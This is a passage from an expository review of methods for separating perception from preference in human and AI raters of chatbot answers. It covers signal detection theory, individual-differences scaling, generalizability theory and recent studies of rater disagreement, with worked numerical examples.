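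Raters can also be wrong when they all agree. In the ultrasound study, all the examiners agreed on 61 growths and were wrong about four of them. They judged one malignant growth to be benign and three benign growths to be malignant. The malignant growth they missed had a sharp outline and an even texture, which usually indicate a benign growth. Another examiner with the same training would probably have made the same mistake, which only the laboratory test revealed.

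Expert labels are a better answer key, but d′ then measures how well a rater reproduces the experts' distinctions. A Facebook reviewer may think the bullying policy is too narrow and label posts accordingly. If she consistently flags more posts of every kind than the policy expert does, the disagreement will appear mainly in c. If she objects to different posts from the ones the policy covers, her d′ will fall, even though she has noticed everything the expert noticed.

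### When perception shifts the criterion

Even with a perfect key, c does not isolate the threshold. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. They simulated observers who had to say whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Every observer always said "long" when the line seemed longer than 6 cm, and the tails affected only how long the lines looked.

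The illusion changed c but not d′. Perceived length in the simulation had a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, so if outward tails make both lines look 0.6 cm longer, both curves move half a standard deviation to the right. The distance between them stays the same, but the observer says "long" more often to both lines, and c falls by 0.5. An observer who saw the lines correctly but lowered the cut-off from 6 cm to 5.4 cm would produce the same data.

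The same can happen with raters. A rater who overestimates how toxic all medicines are will see more danger in every answer about doses. Her low c would suggest that she needs little evidence to call an answer harmful, when her threshold is ordinary and her estimate of the risk is too high. Comparisons don't remove the ambiguity. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts is enabled by online Bayesian estimation of perceptual biases* makes this point about animals choosing between two options, where a bias toward one side can come from what the animal perceives or from how it decides.

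The study of motivated perception used response times to separate biased perception from biased responding. To separate the two in raters, a developer could use the risk estimates and vignettes described in the previous section.

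## Individual-differences scaling: separating how raters see outputs from what they like

Signal detection theory reduces each chatbot answer to a single amount of evidence and needs a correct label for it. But chatbot answers differ in many ways at once, and a quality such as warmth has no correct label. Psychologists who study tastes in food, faces and art have long faced the same difficulty. One of their solutions is to ask people separately how different two items are and which one they like better. The difference judgments show how a person sees the items, and the preferences then show what that person wants from them.

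### Turning ratings of difference into a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns ratings of difference into a map by placing items so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. In *Perceptually Uniform Construction of Illustrative Textures*, Sterzik, Meuschke and colleagues (2023) had 60 people rate the difference between pairs of shading patterns from 1 to 9, without saying which patterns they liked. On the resulting maps, patterns of dots lay along a single curve, while hatched patterns formed two clusters, one with lines in a single direction and one with crossing lines.

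A map made this way has no built-in axes. Rotating it doesn't change the distances between points, so the researcher has to decide what each direction represents.

### Personal weights

Researchers used to average everyone's ratings before drawing the map. They assumed that differences between people were random variation, as Willem Heiser recounts in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society. This is the error view applied to similarity. *Analysis of Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling* (1970), by Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang, replaced the average with a model now known as INDSCAL. Everyone shares one map, but each person stretches or shrinks its dimensions. The squared distance between items i and j for person k is

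d²_k(i, j) = Σ_r w_kr (x_ir − x_jr)²,

where x_ir is item i's position on dimension r and w_kr is person k's weight on that dimension. A weight of 4 doubles distances along the dimension, and a weight of 0 means that the person ignores it. These weights describe how different two items seem, so they correspond to the perceived attributes d_j in the two-stage picture, although they share a letter with the priorities w_j.

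This formula is awkward to fit because the positions enter it squared. Carroll and Chang therefore treated the two copies of each position as separate unknowns. With the weights and one copy held fixed, the other copy can be found by ordinary linear regression. Their algorithm updates the weights and each copy in turn until the values stop changing. The two copies should end up the same because the data are symmetric.

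Personal weights also determine which way the axes point. Suppose one person stretches the map east to west and another stretches it north to south. A single weight per axis can describe both people only if the axes run in those two directions. If everyone had the same weights, the map could be rotated freely.

According to *In Memoriam J. Douglas Carroll 1939–2011*, Chang and Carroll showed in 1980 that INDSCAL could detect colour-blindness. A person who can't tell red from green should have a weight near zero on the red–green dimension, whichever colours that person likes.

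### Ideal points

To add preferences to the map, the *ideal-point model* gives each person a favourite position. The further an item lies from that position, the less the person likes it. The model comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs and his students, and De Leeuw (2005), in *Multidimensional Unfolding*, calls it perhaps the dominant model for preference data. In one simple version,

liking_k(i) = c_k − Σ_r w_kr (x_ir − y_kr)²,

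where y_kr is person k's ideal on dimension r and c_k is a constant.

The main alternative is a linear model, in which more of an attribute is always better or always worse. Ramsay (1980), in *The Joint Analysis of Direct Ratings, Pairwise Preferences, and Dissimilarities*, objects that this may describe children's liking for sugar, but most adults think a drink gets worse past a certain sweetness. The product w · d in the two-stage picture is also linear, so it cannot describe a rater who finds 50 words too few and 500 too many. The linear and ideal-point models make the same predictions when the ideal lies far beyond every item on the map.

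Researchers can estimate ideal points from preferences alone. *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, a 1980s paper by DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg, describes a method that places both products and consumers on a map using only paired comparisons, the same kind of data that trains reward models. But each choice shows only that a person's ideal is on one side of the line halfway between two items. De Leeuw warns that rankings alone often give degenerate maps. When 39 psychologists ranked nine research areas by relevance to their work, an analysis that used only the order of each ranking produced a map that was hard to read because the points were bunched together.

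A map based on preferences can also misrepresent how people see the items. Sawtooth Software, which makes market research tools, gives the example of cups at different temperatures. The hottest and coldest cups may end up close together on the map because the data record only that everyone rejects both. Similarly, a model given only how often each answer lost might not distinguish an answer that refuses to name a dose from one that names a lethal dose.

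### Asking both questions

Ramsay describes a study that avoided this problem. The Pulp and Paper Research Institute of Canada wanted to know which kinds of newsprint made photographs look good. Participants compared eight reproductions of the same photograph in all 28 possible pairs, judging how different the two looked and how much they preferred one to the other. The researchers also measured physical properties such as contrast and mottling. The difference judgments were meant to show which of these properties people noticed, and whether they noticed anything the instruments had not measured.

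To see how this could work with raters, suppose four chatbot answers give the same correct dose but differ in length and in how many warnings they contain. On the shared map, short answers are at 0 and long ones at 2 on the first dimension, and answers with few warnings are at 0 and those with many at 2 on the second. Two raters, Fay and Gus, give these difference ratings:

| Pair | What differs | Fay | Gus |
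|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Warnings | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| P and R | Length | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| P and S | Both | 2.04 | 2.83 |

Both raters can have a weight of 1 on length. Gus's weight on warnings is also 1, but Fay's is only (0.4 / 2)² = 0.04, so she hardly distinguishes an answer with many warnings from one with few. (Only the ratios within each rater matter, since some people use bigger numbers for everything.) Next, they say how much they like each answer out of 10:

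| Answer | Length | Warnings | Fay's liking | Gus's liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Short | Few | 9.84 | 9 |
| Q | Short | Many | 10 | 9 |
| R | Long | Few | 5.84 | 5 |
| S | Long | Many | 6 | 5 |

Under a Bradley–Terry model, Fay would choose Q over P 54% of the time and Gus 50%. A developer who saw only their choices would conclude that both want short answers and neither cares about warnings.

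The difference ratings suggest otherwise. If c is 10 for both raters, the ideal that fits Gus's scores is a short answer with a medium number of warnings, (0, 1), which is equally far from P and Q. Fay's ideal is a short answer with many warnings, (0, 2). She only slightly prefers Q because she barely notices the difference in warnings. If someone pointed out the warnings and her weight on them rose to 1, her liking for P would fall to 6 and she would choose Q 98% of the time, provided her ideal stayed the same. Gus would still choose Q half the time.

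Gus might also be indifferent because he doesn't care about warnings at all, which would require a richer model with separate weights for liking. A fifth answer, short and with a medium number of warnings, would help to tell these explanations apart. He should choose it over P 73% of the time if (0, 1) is his ideal, but only half the time if he doesn't care about warnings.

The method estimates ideals least precisely for raters who overlook a feature, which is where the estimates would be most useful. Fay's ideal on warnings depends on the small gap of 0.16 between her scores for Q and P. If noise removed that gap, her estimated ideal would move from 2 to 1, the same as Gus's. The same error in Gus's scores would move his ideal by only 0.04. Researchers can therefore learn from difference ratings that a rater has missed something long before they can learn from her preferences what she would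 want if she noticed it.

Ramsay recommends estimating the map and the ideals together, because preferences also help locate the items and using all the data reduces error. However, a map based partly on preferences is no longer an independent record of what people saw, which is a reason to estimate the map first when the goal is to separate perception from preference.

### Raters as noisy classifiers

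Machine-learning researchers have applied a similar geometry to labels. In the model of Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), each item i is a point x_i whose coordinates are its attributes. Rater j sees a blurred version of it, adds up the attributes with personal weights ŵ_j, and says "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold τ̂_j. The probability of a "yes" is

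Φ((ŵ_j · x_i − τ̂_j) / σ_j),

where σ_j is the amount of blur and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. A competent rater has a small σ_j, and a biased one has a high or low threshold. With one attribute, this is signal detection theory. In the researchers' set-up, a blur of 0.6 gives a d′ of 2.0 and a blur of 1.5 gives a d′ of about 1.2.

The algorithm estimates the points, weights and thresholds from the labels alone. To test it, Welinder and colleagues asked people to sort 200 pictures of invented creatures into two classes. They told some people that the classes differed in height and others that the classes differed in colour. The model recovered both groups and also identified a few raters who had reversed their labels because the colour instructions were ambiguous. In a preference task, researchers could easily mistake such a misreading for an opposite preference.

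In another test, 40 people looked at each of 240 photographs and said whether they could see a duck. One group of raters accepted only ducks, another also accepted grebes, and a third also accepted both grebes and geese. The model's labels were 75.4% correct, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote.

The labels reveal informative groups of raters but don't explain why the groups differ. The third group may not have been able to tell a goose from a duck, or may have used "duck" loosely for any waterbird. In the experiment with invented creatures, the researchers knew why raters relied on different attributes only because they had given the raters different instructions. A rater who used height because she could hardly tell the colours apart would have looked the same in the data as one told to use height. The model also assumes that each image has a true class, which is more reasonable for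 ducks than for a quality like warmth.

### Ten datasets and four models

To see what form the differences between people's judgments take, Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Each item has a position on a shared map with eight dimensions. A neural network reads some of a person's judgments and summarizes that person in four numbers, and a second network uses the summary to predict the person's other judgments. Higashi compared four versions, each more flexible than the one before:

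- D0 predicts the same judgments for everyone.
- D1 lets people give each dimension more or less weight, as in INDSCAL, but everyone agrees which end is better.
- D2 also lets people mix dimensions or reverse them, so that one person's merit can be another's fault.
- D3 adds a personal adjustment for each item, which nothing about the item's position on the map can predict.

All the tests used people whose data had been left out of training. If predictions stop improving at D1, for instance, differences in emphasis are enough to describe how people differ. The table shows the gains from D0 to D1 and from D1 to D2, measured by the correlation between predicted and actual judgments or, in the two odd-one-out tasks, by the share of correct predictions.

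| Dataset | Task | What it measured | Raters | Gain from D1 | Further gain from D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, experiment 1 | Arrange faces by personality | Similarity | 1,751 | +0.001 | +0.018 |
| Xu, experiment 2 | Arrange faces by personality | Similarity | 1,682 | +0.039 | +0.002 |
| AVFS | Pick the odd face out of three | Similarity | 504 | +0.061 | −0.009 |
| FaceSim3D (still images) | Pick the odd face out of three | Similarity | 1,219 | +0.007 | −0.003 |
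| London Set | Rate attractiveness | Liking | 2,501 | +0.033 | +0.001 |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | Rate attractiveness | Liking | 60 | +0.001 | +0.006 |
| LAPIS | Rate artworks | Liking | 551 | +0.123 | +0.021 |
| AADB | Rate photographs | Liking | 55 | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| EVA | Rate photographs | Liking | 175 | +0.017 | +0.020 |
| Jester | Rate jokes | Liking | 10,849 | +0.039 | +0.004 |

Reweighting was sufficient for most of the face data. The clearest exception is the first Xu experiment, where only D2 helped, but people's judgments there were too inconsistent for simulations to establish why. D3 never improved predictions for faces that a person had not yet judged. The gains look small partly because the average rating already predicts much of what a person will say. When two artworks had nearly the same average rating, D1 picked the one that a given person rated higher 62% of the time, compared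 with 57% for faces in the London Set.

For the artworks, by contrast, D2 clearly helped. To find out why, Higashi estimated each person's weights directly from their own ratings and compared them with the population's. People differed most in how they rated abstract art relative to figurative art. Most favoured figurative art, but 28% had the opposite preference (24% to 30% with other methods of describing the images). The scores had a single peak and a tail that crossed zero, rather than forming two separate groups. Similarly, a bell curve centred 0.62 standard deviations above zero would put 27% of people below zero.

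A rater can be on the opposite side of this one axis without having opposite taste overall. Across all eight dimensions, only 9.6% of the LAPIS raters had weights that pointed away from the population's. For attractiveness, the figures were 1.6% in the London Set and zero in SCUT-FBP5500.

The size of the tail depended heavily on who was rating. When 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks, only 3.1% had weights that pointed away from the population's, compared with 9.6% in LAPIS. The gain from D2 was a third as large. Reducing LAPIS to the same number of raters and ratings did not remove the difference, so it probably came from the raters themselves, though the two groups also used different rating scales. This group also rated fashion and landscapes, and those with unusual weights for art were no more likely than the others to have unusual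 weights there. A developer who finds that raters agree on which end of an attribute is better therefore can't assume the same agreement among other raters or on other kinds of task.

Disagreement alone did not predict reversals either. Across the ten datasets, people agreed least about jokes, yet D2 added almost nothing for that dataset.

The comparison was not preregistered, and Higashi proposed the four models after analysing the first dataset. A small gain from D2 also doesn't rule out reversals, because D1 can fit one if its map contains two copies of a dimension pointing in opposite directions, as it did for abstract art. The direct estimates of each person's weights are therefore better evidence than the last column of the table.

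### Similarity in some people, liking in others

None of the ten datasets includes both similarity and liking judgments from the same people, so the study cannot separate perception from preference within a person. If a London Set rater has a small weight on some feature of faces, the rater may hardly notice that feature or may not care about it.

A weight with a reversed sign is easier to interpret than one near zero, because poor perception shrinks weights towards zero but rarely reverses them. Someone who consistently rates abstract paintings higher when most people rate them lower has almost certainly noticed that they are abstract, and probably has different taste or possibly a different understanding of the question. Likewise, in feedback data, a rater who reliably picks the longer answer when most pick the shorter one would be better evidence of differing priorities than a rater who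 seems indifferent to length.

Similarity data could not have shown reversals, because reversing a dimension leaves all the distances unchanged. The finding that people rarely reverse a dimension of faces therefore depends on the attractiveness ratings. In the similarity tasks, D2 could only detect people who mix dimensions.

### A shared map

INDSCAL assumes that everyone uses the same dimensions, even if some people give them no weight. IDIOSCAL relaxes this assumption by letting each person's map rotate before the weights apply, according to a guide to scaling programs from the Dutch statistical society VVSOR (2020). IDIOSCAL would suit a rater who treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, because she combines two attributes that others separate.

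Scaling can find lasting habits of perception, but rare or isolated differences between raters are harder to fit. If one rater in ten recognises a coded slur, the dimension that separates coded messages from innocent ones may never appear on a map fitted to everybody. By contrast, the rater who missed the wrong dose may notice errors well in most answers, so a lower weight on accuracy would misdescribe her. Her mistake resembles one of D3's adjustments for a single item. D3 did not help with new faces, and there is little reason to expect one missed error to predict the next, so isolated mistakes need a direct check.

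### Enough judgments

INDSCAL originally required every person to judge every pair. Higashi's approach needs far fewer judgments per person because it learns the map from other people. In each trial of the second Xu experiment, people arranged three to eight faces. The correlation between D1's predictions and new arrangements was 0.325 after five trials, 0.337 after 20 and 0.338 after 40.

Chatbot answers would be harder to compare than faces. A person can compare eight faces at a glance, and arranging them once gives 28 distances, but comparing eight answers means reading them all. Different raters must also judge some of the same answers, and PRISM mostly lacks this overlap.

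A model could place new answers on the map from their text, but results on the study's one text dataset were weak. Predictions from the wording of unseen jokes correlated at only 0.21 with the jokes' average ratings, compared with 0.42 for predictions from photographs of unseen faces. Newer language models may well represent chatbot answers better than this older method represented jokes.

### Weights that reflect what people care about

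Similarity ratings may also reflect what people think matters. Heiser describes an INDSCAL weight as the "relative salience, or importance" of a dimension, but a rater can notice a difference without considering it important. If Fay rated P and Q as almost identical because she considers warnings boilerplate, her small weight reflects her priorities, and pointing out the warnings wouldn't change her rating.

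Some evidence suggests that people partly choose what to count as similar. In the Xu experiments, participants described afterwards how they had arranged the faces. These descriptions alone predicted their arrangements slightly better than the average arrangement did, raising the correlation by 0.017 in one experiment and 0.008 in the other. The weights therefore reflect, at least to a small extent, a strategy that people can describe.

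Researchers can sometimes measure similarity without asking people to judge it. In *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing*, Rebaudo, Llanos and colleagues (2022) scaled brain responses to four Mandarin tones in 14 Mandarin speakers and 14 English speakers. Two tones counted as similar if they produced similar electrical recordings, regardless of what the listener thought was important. But the method averages recordings from 1,000 repetitions of each short sound, so it would be of little use for comparing paragraphs.

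For raters, an easier check is to ask a question with a known answer, such as which of the two outputs contains more warnings. If Fay can't tell, her small weight reflects perception, but if she answers easily, it probably reflects what she considers important.

None of these scaling studies applied the paired design to language-model outputs. A first attempt could copy the newsprint study. Each person would rate all 28 pairs of eight answers to one prompt for difference and, on another day, for preference. The researchers could then point out an attribute to everyone and ask for the preferences again. If raters with small weights on that attribute change their choices much more than the others, those small weights probably reflected a failure to notice it.

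## How much of the disagreement each cause explains

A developer who knows how raters can differ still has to find out which difference matters most. Researchers who study examiners have long divided disagreement into its sources using *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It separates a rater's general severity from random variation between occasions and from the rater's reactions to particular items, but it cannot show whether those reactions come from perception or from priorities. Researchers in a few studies have tried to find out by also asking raters about individual attributes.

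### Dividing up the scores

Suppose rater r scores answer i on occasion o. Generalizability theory writes the score as

score = m + a_i + s_r + p_ir + e_iro.

Here m is the average of all scores, and a_i is how far the answer's average lies above or below m. The rater's stable severity is s_r, which is negative for a strict rater. The rater-by-item pattern, p_ir, is how much this rater likes this answer beyond what a_i and s_r would predict, and e_iro is occasion noise. If these parts vary independently, the average squared gap between two raters' scores for the same answer is

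2(σ²_s + σ²_p + σ²_e),

where each σ² is the variance of one part. The answer's quality drops out because both raters score the same answer.

A small invented example shows how to estimate the parts. Ida and Hal score four answers out of 10:

| Answer | Ida | Hal | Ida minus Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | +3 |

The average squared gap is (25 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 9. Ida scores 2 points higher on average, and a constant gap of 2 would give 2² = 4, so severity accounts for 4 of the 9. The other 5 combine the rater-by-item pattern with occasion noise. To separate these, both raters have to score the answers again. If each rater's new scores differ from their old ones by an average squared gap of 2, noise accounts for 2 of the 9, which leaves 3 for the pattern. The shares are then 44% severity, 33% pattern and 22% noise. (A real analysis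 would use many more answers and correct for small samples.)

Without the second round, a researcher would know only that pattern and noise together make up 56%. Most feedback datasets have no second round.

The shares also depend on how a developer uses the scores. If Ida and Hal each scored 100 answers and the developer compared their averages, pattern and noise would mostly average out, and severity would account for 99% of the expected squared gap. If the developer looked only at how much higher each scored one answer than another, severity would cancel out, leaving 60% pattern and 40% noise.

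In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied the method to three AI judges that rated the safety of 141 chatbot answers. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, their reactions to particular answers for 16.7%, and their reactions to rewordings of the instructions for 12.4%. Noise between repeated judgments contributed less than 0.5%, but only because the average covered so many judgments; it was a large component for single answers. These percentages may not hold for human raters.

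### Splitting the pattern into perception and priorities

A rater who misses an error and a rater who doesn't mind it can have the same p_ir. The two-stage picture allows a further split if somebody has measured what each rater perceived. Let w₁ and d₁ be one rater's weights and perceived differences, w₂ and d₂ another's, and w̄ and d̄ the averages of the two. Then

w₁ · d₁ − w₂ · d₂ = w̄ · (d₁ − d₂) + (w₁ − w₂) · d̄.

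The term containing d₁ − d₂ is the part of the gap due to perception, and the term containing w₁ − w₂ is the part due to priorities.

In the wrong-dose example, the rater who missed the error and the rater who preferred brevity each had a total of 1 in favour of A, while the rater who picked B had a total of −2. Each A voter differs from the B voter by 3 points. The rater who missed the error has the same weights as the B voter, so her 3-point difference comes entirely from perception. The rater who preferred brevity noticed the same things as the B voter, so his difference comes entirely from priorities.

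The two raters who chose A also differ from each other, by 2 points in perception and 2 points in priorities. These differences cancel, so the two raters agree, and a study of disagreements alone would miss them.

### Twenty-one AI judges

JudgeProfile, published in September 2026, is the largest attempt to measure perception and priorities separately. Cao and colleagues gave 21 AI models 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each model chose the better answer overall in every pair and, in separate requests, judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth, verbosity or factual accuracy. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million requests. They counted an attribute judgment only if the model chose the same answer both times.

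Cao and colleagues excluded the two smallest models from the main analysis, which picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. Among the other 19 models, pairs of judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgments, and pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. The paper calls this *hidden consensus*. In one case, 11 judges preferred a list of home exercises and 8 preferred an answer that advised seeing a doctor and a trainer. All 19 rated the list more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent judgments on insight rated the other answer more insightful.

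The judges' priorities, estimated with the two-stage formula, differed more clearly. Weights estimated from two halves of the same judge's data had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. The correlation was 0.58 when the researchers replaced each judge's own attribute judgments with the majority's. That check is weaker than it looks, because a judge that often overlooks errors will get a small weight on the majority's view of correctness even if it values correctness highly.

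### How strong the consensus is

An agreement rate of 85.9% still allows important differences in perception. When two judges chose different winners, they both had a consistent view on about 19 of the 87 attributes on average, so at that rate they would typically conflict on two or three of them. One conflict on an important attribute may be enough to change the winner.

Conflicts were most common on some of the attributes that mattered most. With all 21 judges included, those who chose different winners agreed on 66.0% of judgments about final-answer correctness and 64.2% about factual accuracy, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement averaged 87.1% for the quarter of attributes with the smallest weights and 76.8% for the quarter with the largest. There were exceptions, such as harmfulness, which had 91.5% agreement.

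Judges who chose different winners agreed on verbosity almost as often as judges who chose the same winner (92.5% versus 93.5%), but they agreed on final-answer correctness much less often (66.0% versus 91.9%). Disagreement about correctness may have led them to choose different winners, or each judge may have been more inclined to call the answer it preferred correct.

The consistency filter also inflates agreement on attributes relative to agreement on overall winners. Cao and colleagues asked for the overall winner only once, in one order, so they could not filter out inconsistent verdicts on it. When they also used a single reading of each attribute, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on overall winners. When they counted "no clear direction" as a separate answer, judges agreed less about attributes (kappa 0.43) than about winners (kappa 0.49).

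Two further tests roughly indicate how much perception and priorities each contribute. Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges were both consistent on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they conflicted on at least one attribute. Different priorities could explain the 14.5%, but so could noise, attributes on which one judge had no consistent view, or disagreement about how large a difference was. With at least 40 shared attributes, the rate of different choices fell to 7.5%, although answers that differ clearly in so many ways may also be easier to choose between.

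In the other test, the researchers predicted each judge's choices after replacing part of its profile with another judge's. A judge's own perceptions and weights predicted 82.2% of its choices. Replacing its weights lowered this to 79.9%, and replacing its perceptions lowered it to 73.9%. Perception mattered more here, which seems at odds with the idea that judges see much the same things. Cao and colleagues caution that the two swaps are not equally large changes, so the drops don't measure how much each cause contributes to disagreement.

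Fitting new weights to each dataset's labels, while leaving the attribute judgments unchanged, still raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Much of the gain came from one dataset in which the correct answer was always the plainer one. Without it, the average gain was 4.0 points. Agreement rose by 16.5 points on a set of human votes but fell by 2.4 on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness. New weights cannot correct a judge's mistake about which answer is right. But they raised agreement by 7.8 points on another dataset with correctness-based comparisons, so the type of label doesn't fully predict the gain.

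### Seven human raters

Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 23 pairs of answers, 21 of which had divided the AI judges. The raters first chose an overall winner and then compared the answers on two or three attributes. On the 21 disputed pairs, two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. When two raters chose different winners, they still agreed on 89.9% of attribute judgments.

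The clearest example is the case about choosing a stand mixer, where every rater gave the same answers to all three attribute questions but their overall votes split evenly. The majority of human raters and the majority of AI judges also agreed on 54 of the 55 attribute questions, but they chose the same overall winner in only 13 of the 22 cases where the human raters had a majority winner.

The gap between 57.6% and 92.8% partly results from how the researchers chose the cases. They selected pairs that had split the AI judges, which makes low agreement on the winner likely, and curated the set so that the differences between answers were easy to inspect. On the two control pairs, which had not split the AI judges, all seven people agreed on the winner, but only 84.7% of their attribute judgments matched.

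Asking raters about two or three attributes can also miss the one that divided them. In one case, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. In answer A, the assistant says it has no concept of time and offers to explain how to set an alarm. In answer B, it promises to send the reminder. All seven raters said A was more open about its limitations and B was more direct, but they split three to four on which answer they preferred.

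This apparent difference in priorities could instead be a difference in whether the raters thought the assistant could really send a reminder, which nobody asked them. Even if all seven wanted the same thing, those who believed the promise had a good reason to choose B, and the rest had a good reason to choose A.

### Inferring qualities from cues

The attribute questions measure perception as a single step. The lens model, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955, divides it into noticing cues in the text and inferring a quality from them. For example, accurate answers may often contain precise figures, but some invented answers contain them too. A reader can therefore identify every cue correctly and still misjudge a quality such as accuracy.

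The model also shows why it is risky to treat a rater's response to a cue as a priority. The effect of a cue on the overall rating is

Σ (effect of the cue on a perceived attribute × priority of that attribute),

summed over all the attributes. A reader who infers a lot from an extra paragraph but cares little about informativeness can therefore respond to it exactly like one who infers little and cares a lot.

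Chen and colleagues used the lens model to study 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants in PRISM. They compared ratings only within a conversation, where the person and the prompt stayed the same. Of the 12 text features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have liked length itself or taken it as a cue to something else, and the PRISM survey did not include a question about length.

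### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen and colleagues then asked whether people reward the attributes they say they care about. The answer depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. For factuality, one measure counted numbers and capitalized words in the text, and another averaged other participants' perceptions of how factual each AI model's answers were.

With the text measures, participants who gave an attribute higher priority did not reward it more than others did, with an average effect of 0.00 points. The effect was 0.85 points with other people's perceptions and 0.33 points with a combination of text features chosen to predict perceptions. Most of the text measures barely tracked what people perceived, so a researcher who relied on them alone could have wrongly concluded that stated priorities were unrelated to ratings.

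The 0.85 might have reflected a general liking for better models, so Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute. The average effect disappeared, which suggests the link is specific to the attribute. However, there were only 21 models, and those that seemed strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on the others too. The measure is also indirect, because the averages describe a model's answers in general and can't show what a participant perceived in the particular answer being rated.

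### Personal weights in PRISM

The same study comes closest to separating stable differences between people from variation within one person. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the weight on each text feature varied between participants and between conversations with the same participant. The table gives both as standard deviations, and the last column is calculated from their squares.

| Text feature | Variation between people | Variation between one person's conversations | Share that is stable |
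|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.171 | 0.171 | 50% |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | 0.121 | 0.131 | 46% |
| Numbers and capitalized words | 0.085 | 0.124 | 32% |
| Coherence | 0.100 | 0.162 | 28% |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.002 | 0.156 | 0% |

Some of the variation between conversations is due to participants asking about different things, rather than to occasion noise. For example, length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

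The average weight on length was 0.23 on the same scale. If people's weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would consistently favour shorter answers, other things being equal. Most would favour longer answers and differ only in how strongly, which is similar to what Higashi found for most judgments of faces.

These differences explain a small part of the variation in ratings. The weights are measured in units of the typical spread of a participant's ratings within a conversation, so squaring a weight gives roughly the share of variation it explains. By this calculation, the general liking for longer answers explains about 5%, stable personal differences in that liking explain 3%, and changes between conversations explain another 3%. Even when Chen and colleagues combined all 12 features with the AI model's identity and the answer's position, they explained only 26%. The rest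 could include perceptions and priorities that the text features don't capture, as well as noise.

Personal information also did little to improve prediction. A model that ignored who was rating put 65.8% of unseen pairs in the right order. Among the types of personal information, participants' written requests for things like shorter answers improved accuracy the most, by 0.13 percentage points. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. A more flexible model that still ignored who was rating raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

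People may differ more than this suggests, because short histories can hide real differences. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, and weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. When Chen and colleagues simulated people whose weights on length differed as much as the table shows, the correlation was still only 0.04. However, a method that relied on fewer statistical assumptions could not rule out that there were no stable differences in the weight on length.

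### Seven readers of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a smaller study, found much less agreement about attributes. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. For each pair, they chose the story they preferred overall and the one that was stronger on each of five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and how much emotion it provoked. One story in each pair came from a "reasoning" model, trained to work through problems step by step, and the other came from a model without that training. The students did not know which was which.

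One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 37% of pairs and another in 80%, a wider gap than chance would normally produce. When the researchers estimated how much weight each reader gave to each quality, they found that two readers relied more on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to several qualities. For six of the seven readers, judgments of at least one quality matched the overall choice well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers concluded that the readers disagreed mainly because they weighted the qualities differently.

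Their data support a weaker conclusion. Two readers agreed on the overall winner 51.9% of the time and on the individual qualities 52% to 59% of the time. Readers who disagree this much about which story is more authentic would often choose different winners even if they used the same weights. A reader may also call a story engaging because she has already decided she likes it, which would make her choices look consistent without revealing her priorities. Sixty choices are few for estimating a person's five weights. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study can't separate any of these effects from occasion noise.

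Cao and colleagues' raters may have agreed more because they answered easier questions. Raters can usually tell easily which answer gives more examples, but deciding which story shows more empathy already requires a good deal of evaluation.

### No overall percentage

None of these studies gives an overall percentage for human feedback. The table includes three studies from earlier sections for comparison.

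| Study | Task | What it separates | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, AI judges | Comparing 50,013 pairs of answers | Perceived attributes and priorities | 85.9% agreement on attributes when winners differed | Attributes have no advantage over winners without the consistency filter |
| Cao and colleagues, human raters | Comparing 21 disputed pairs | Perceived attributes and priorities | 57.6% agreement on winners, 92.8% on attributes | Curated cases with two or three attributes each |
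| Chen and colleagues | Rating chatbot answers in PRISM | Stable personal weights and variation between conversations | Half of the variation in the weight on length was stable | Weights on text features mix perception with priorities |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Comparing 60 pairs of stories | Perceived qualities and priorities | 52% agreement on winners, 52% to 59% on qualities | Seven readers and no repeated pairs |
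| Messing | AI judges rating safety | Severity, pattern and noise | Severity 43.8%, rater-by-item pattern 16.7% | Shares apply to an average score from AI judges |
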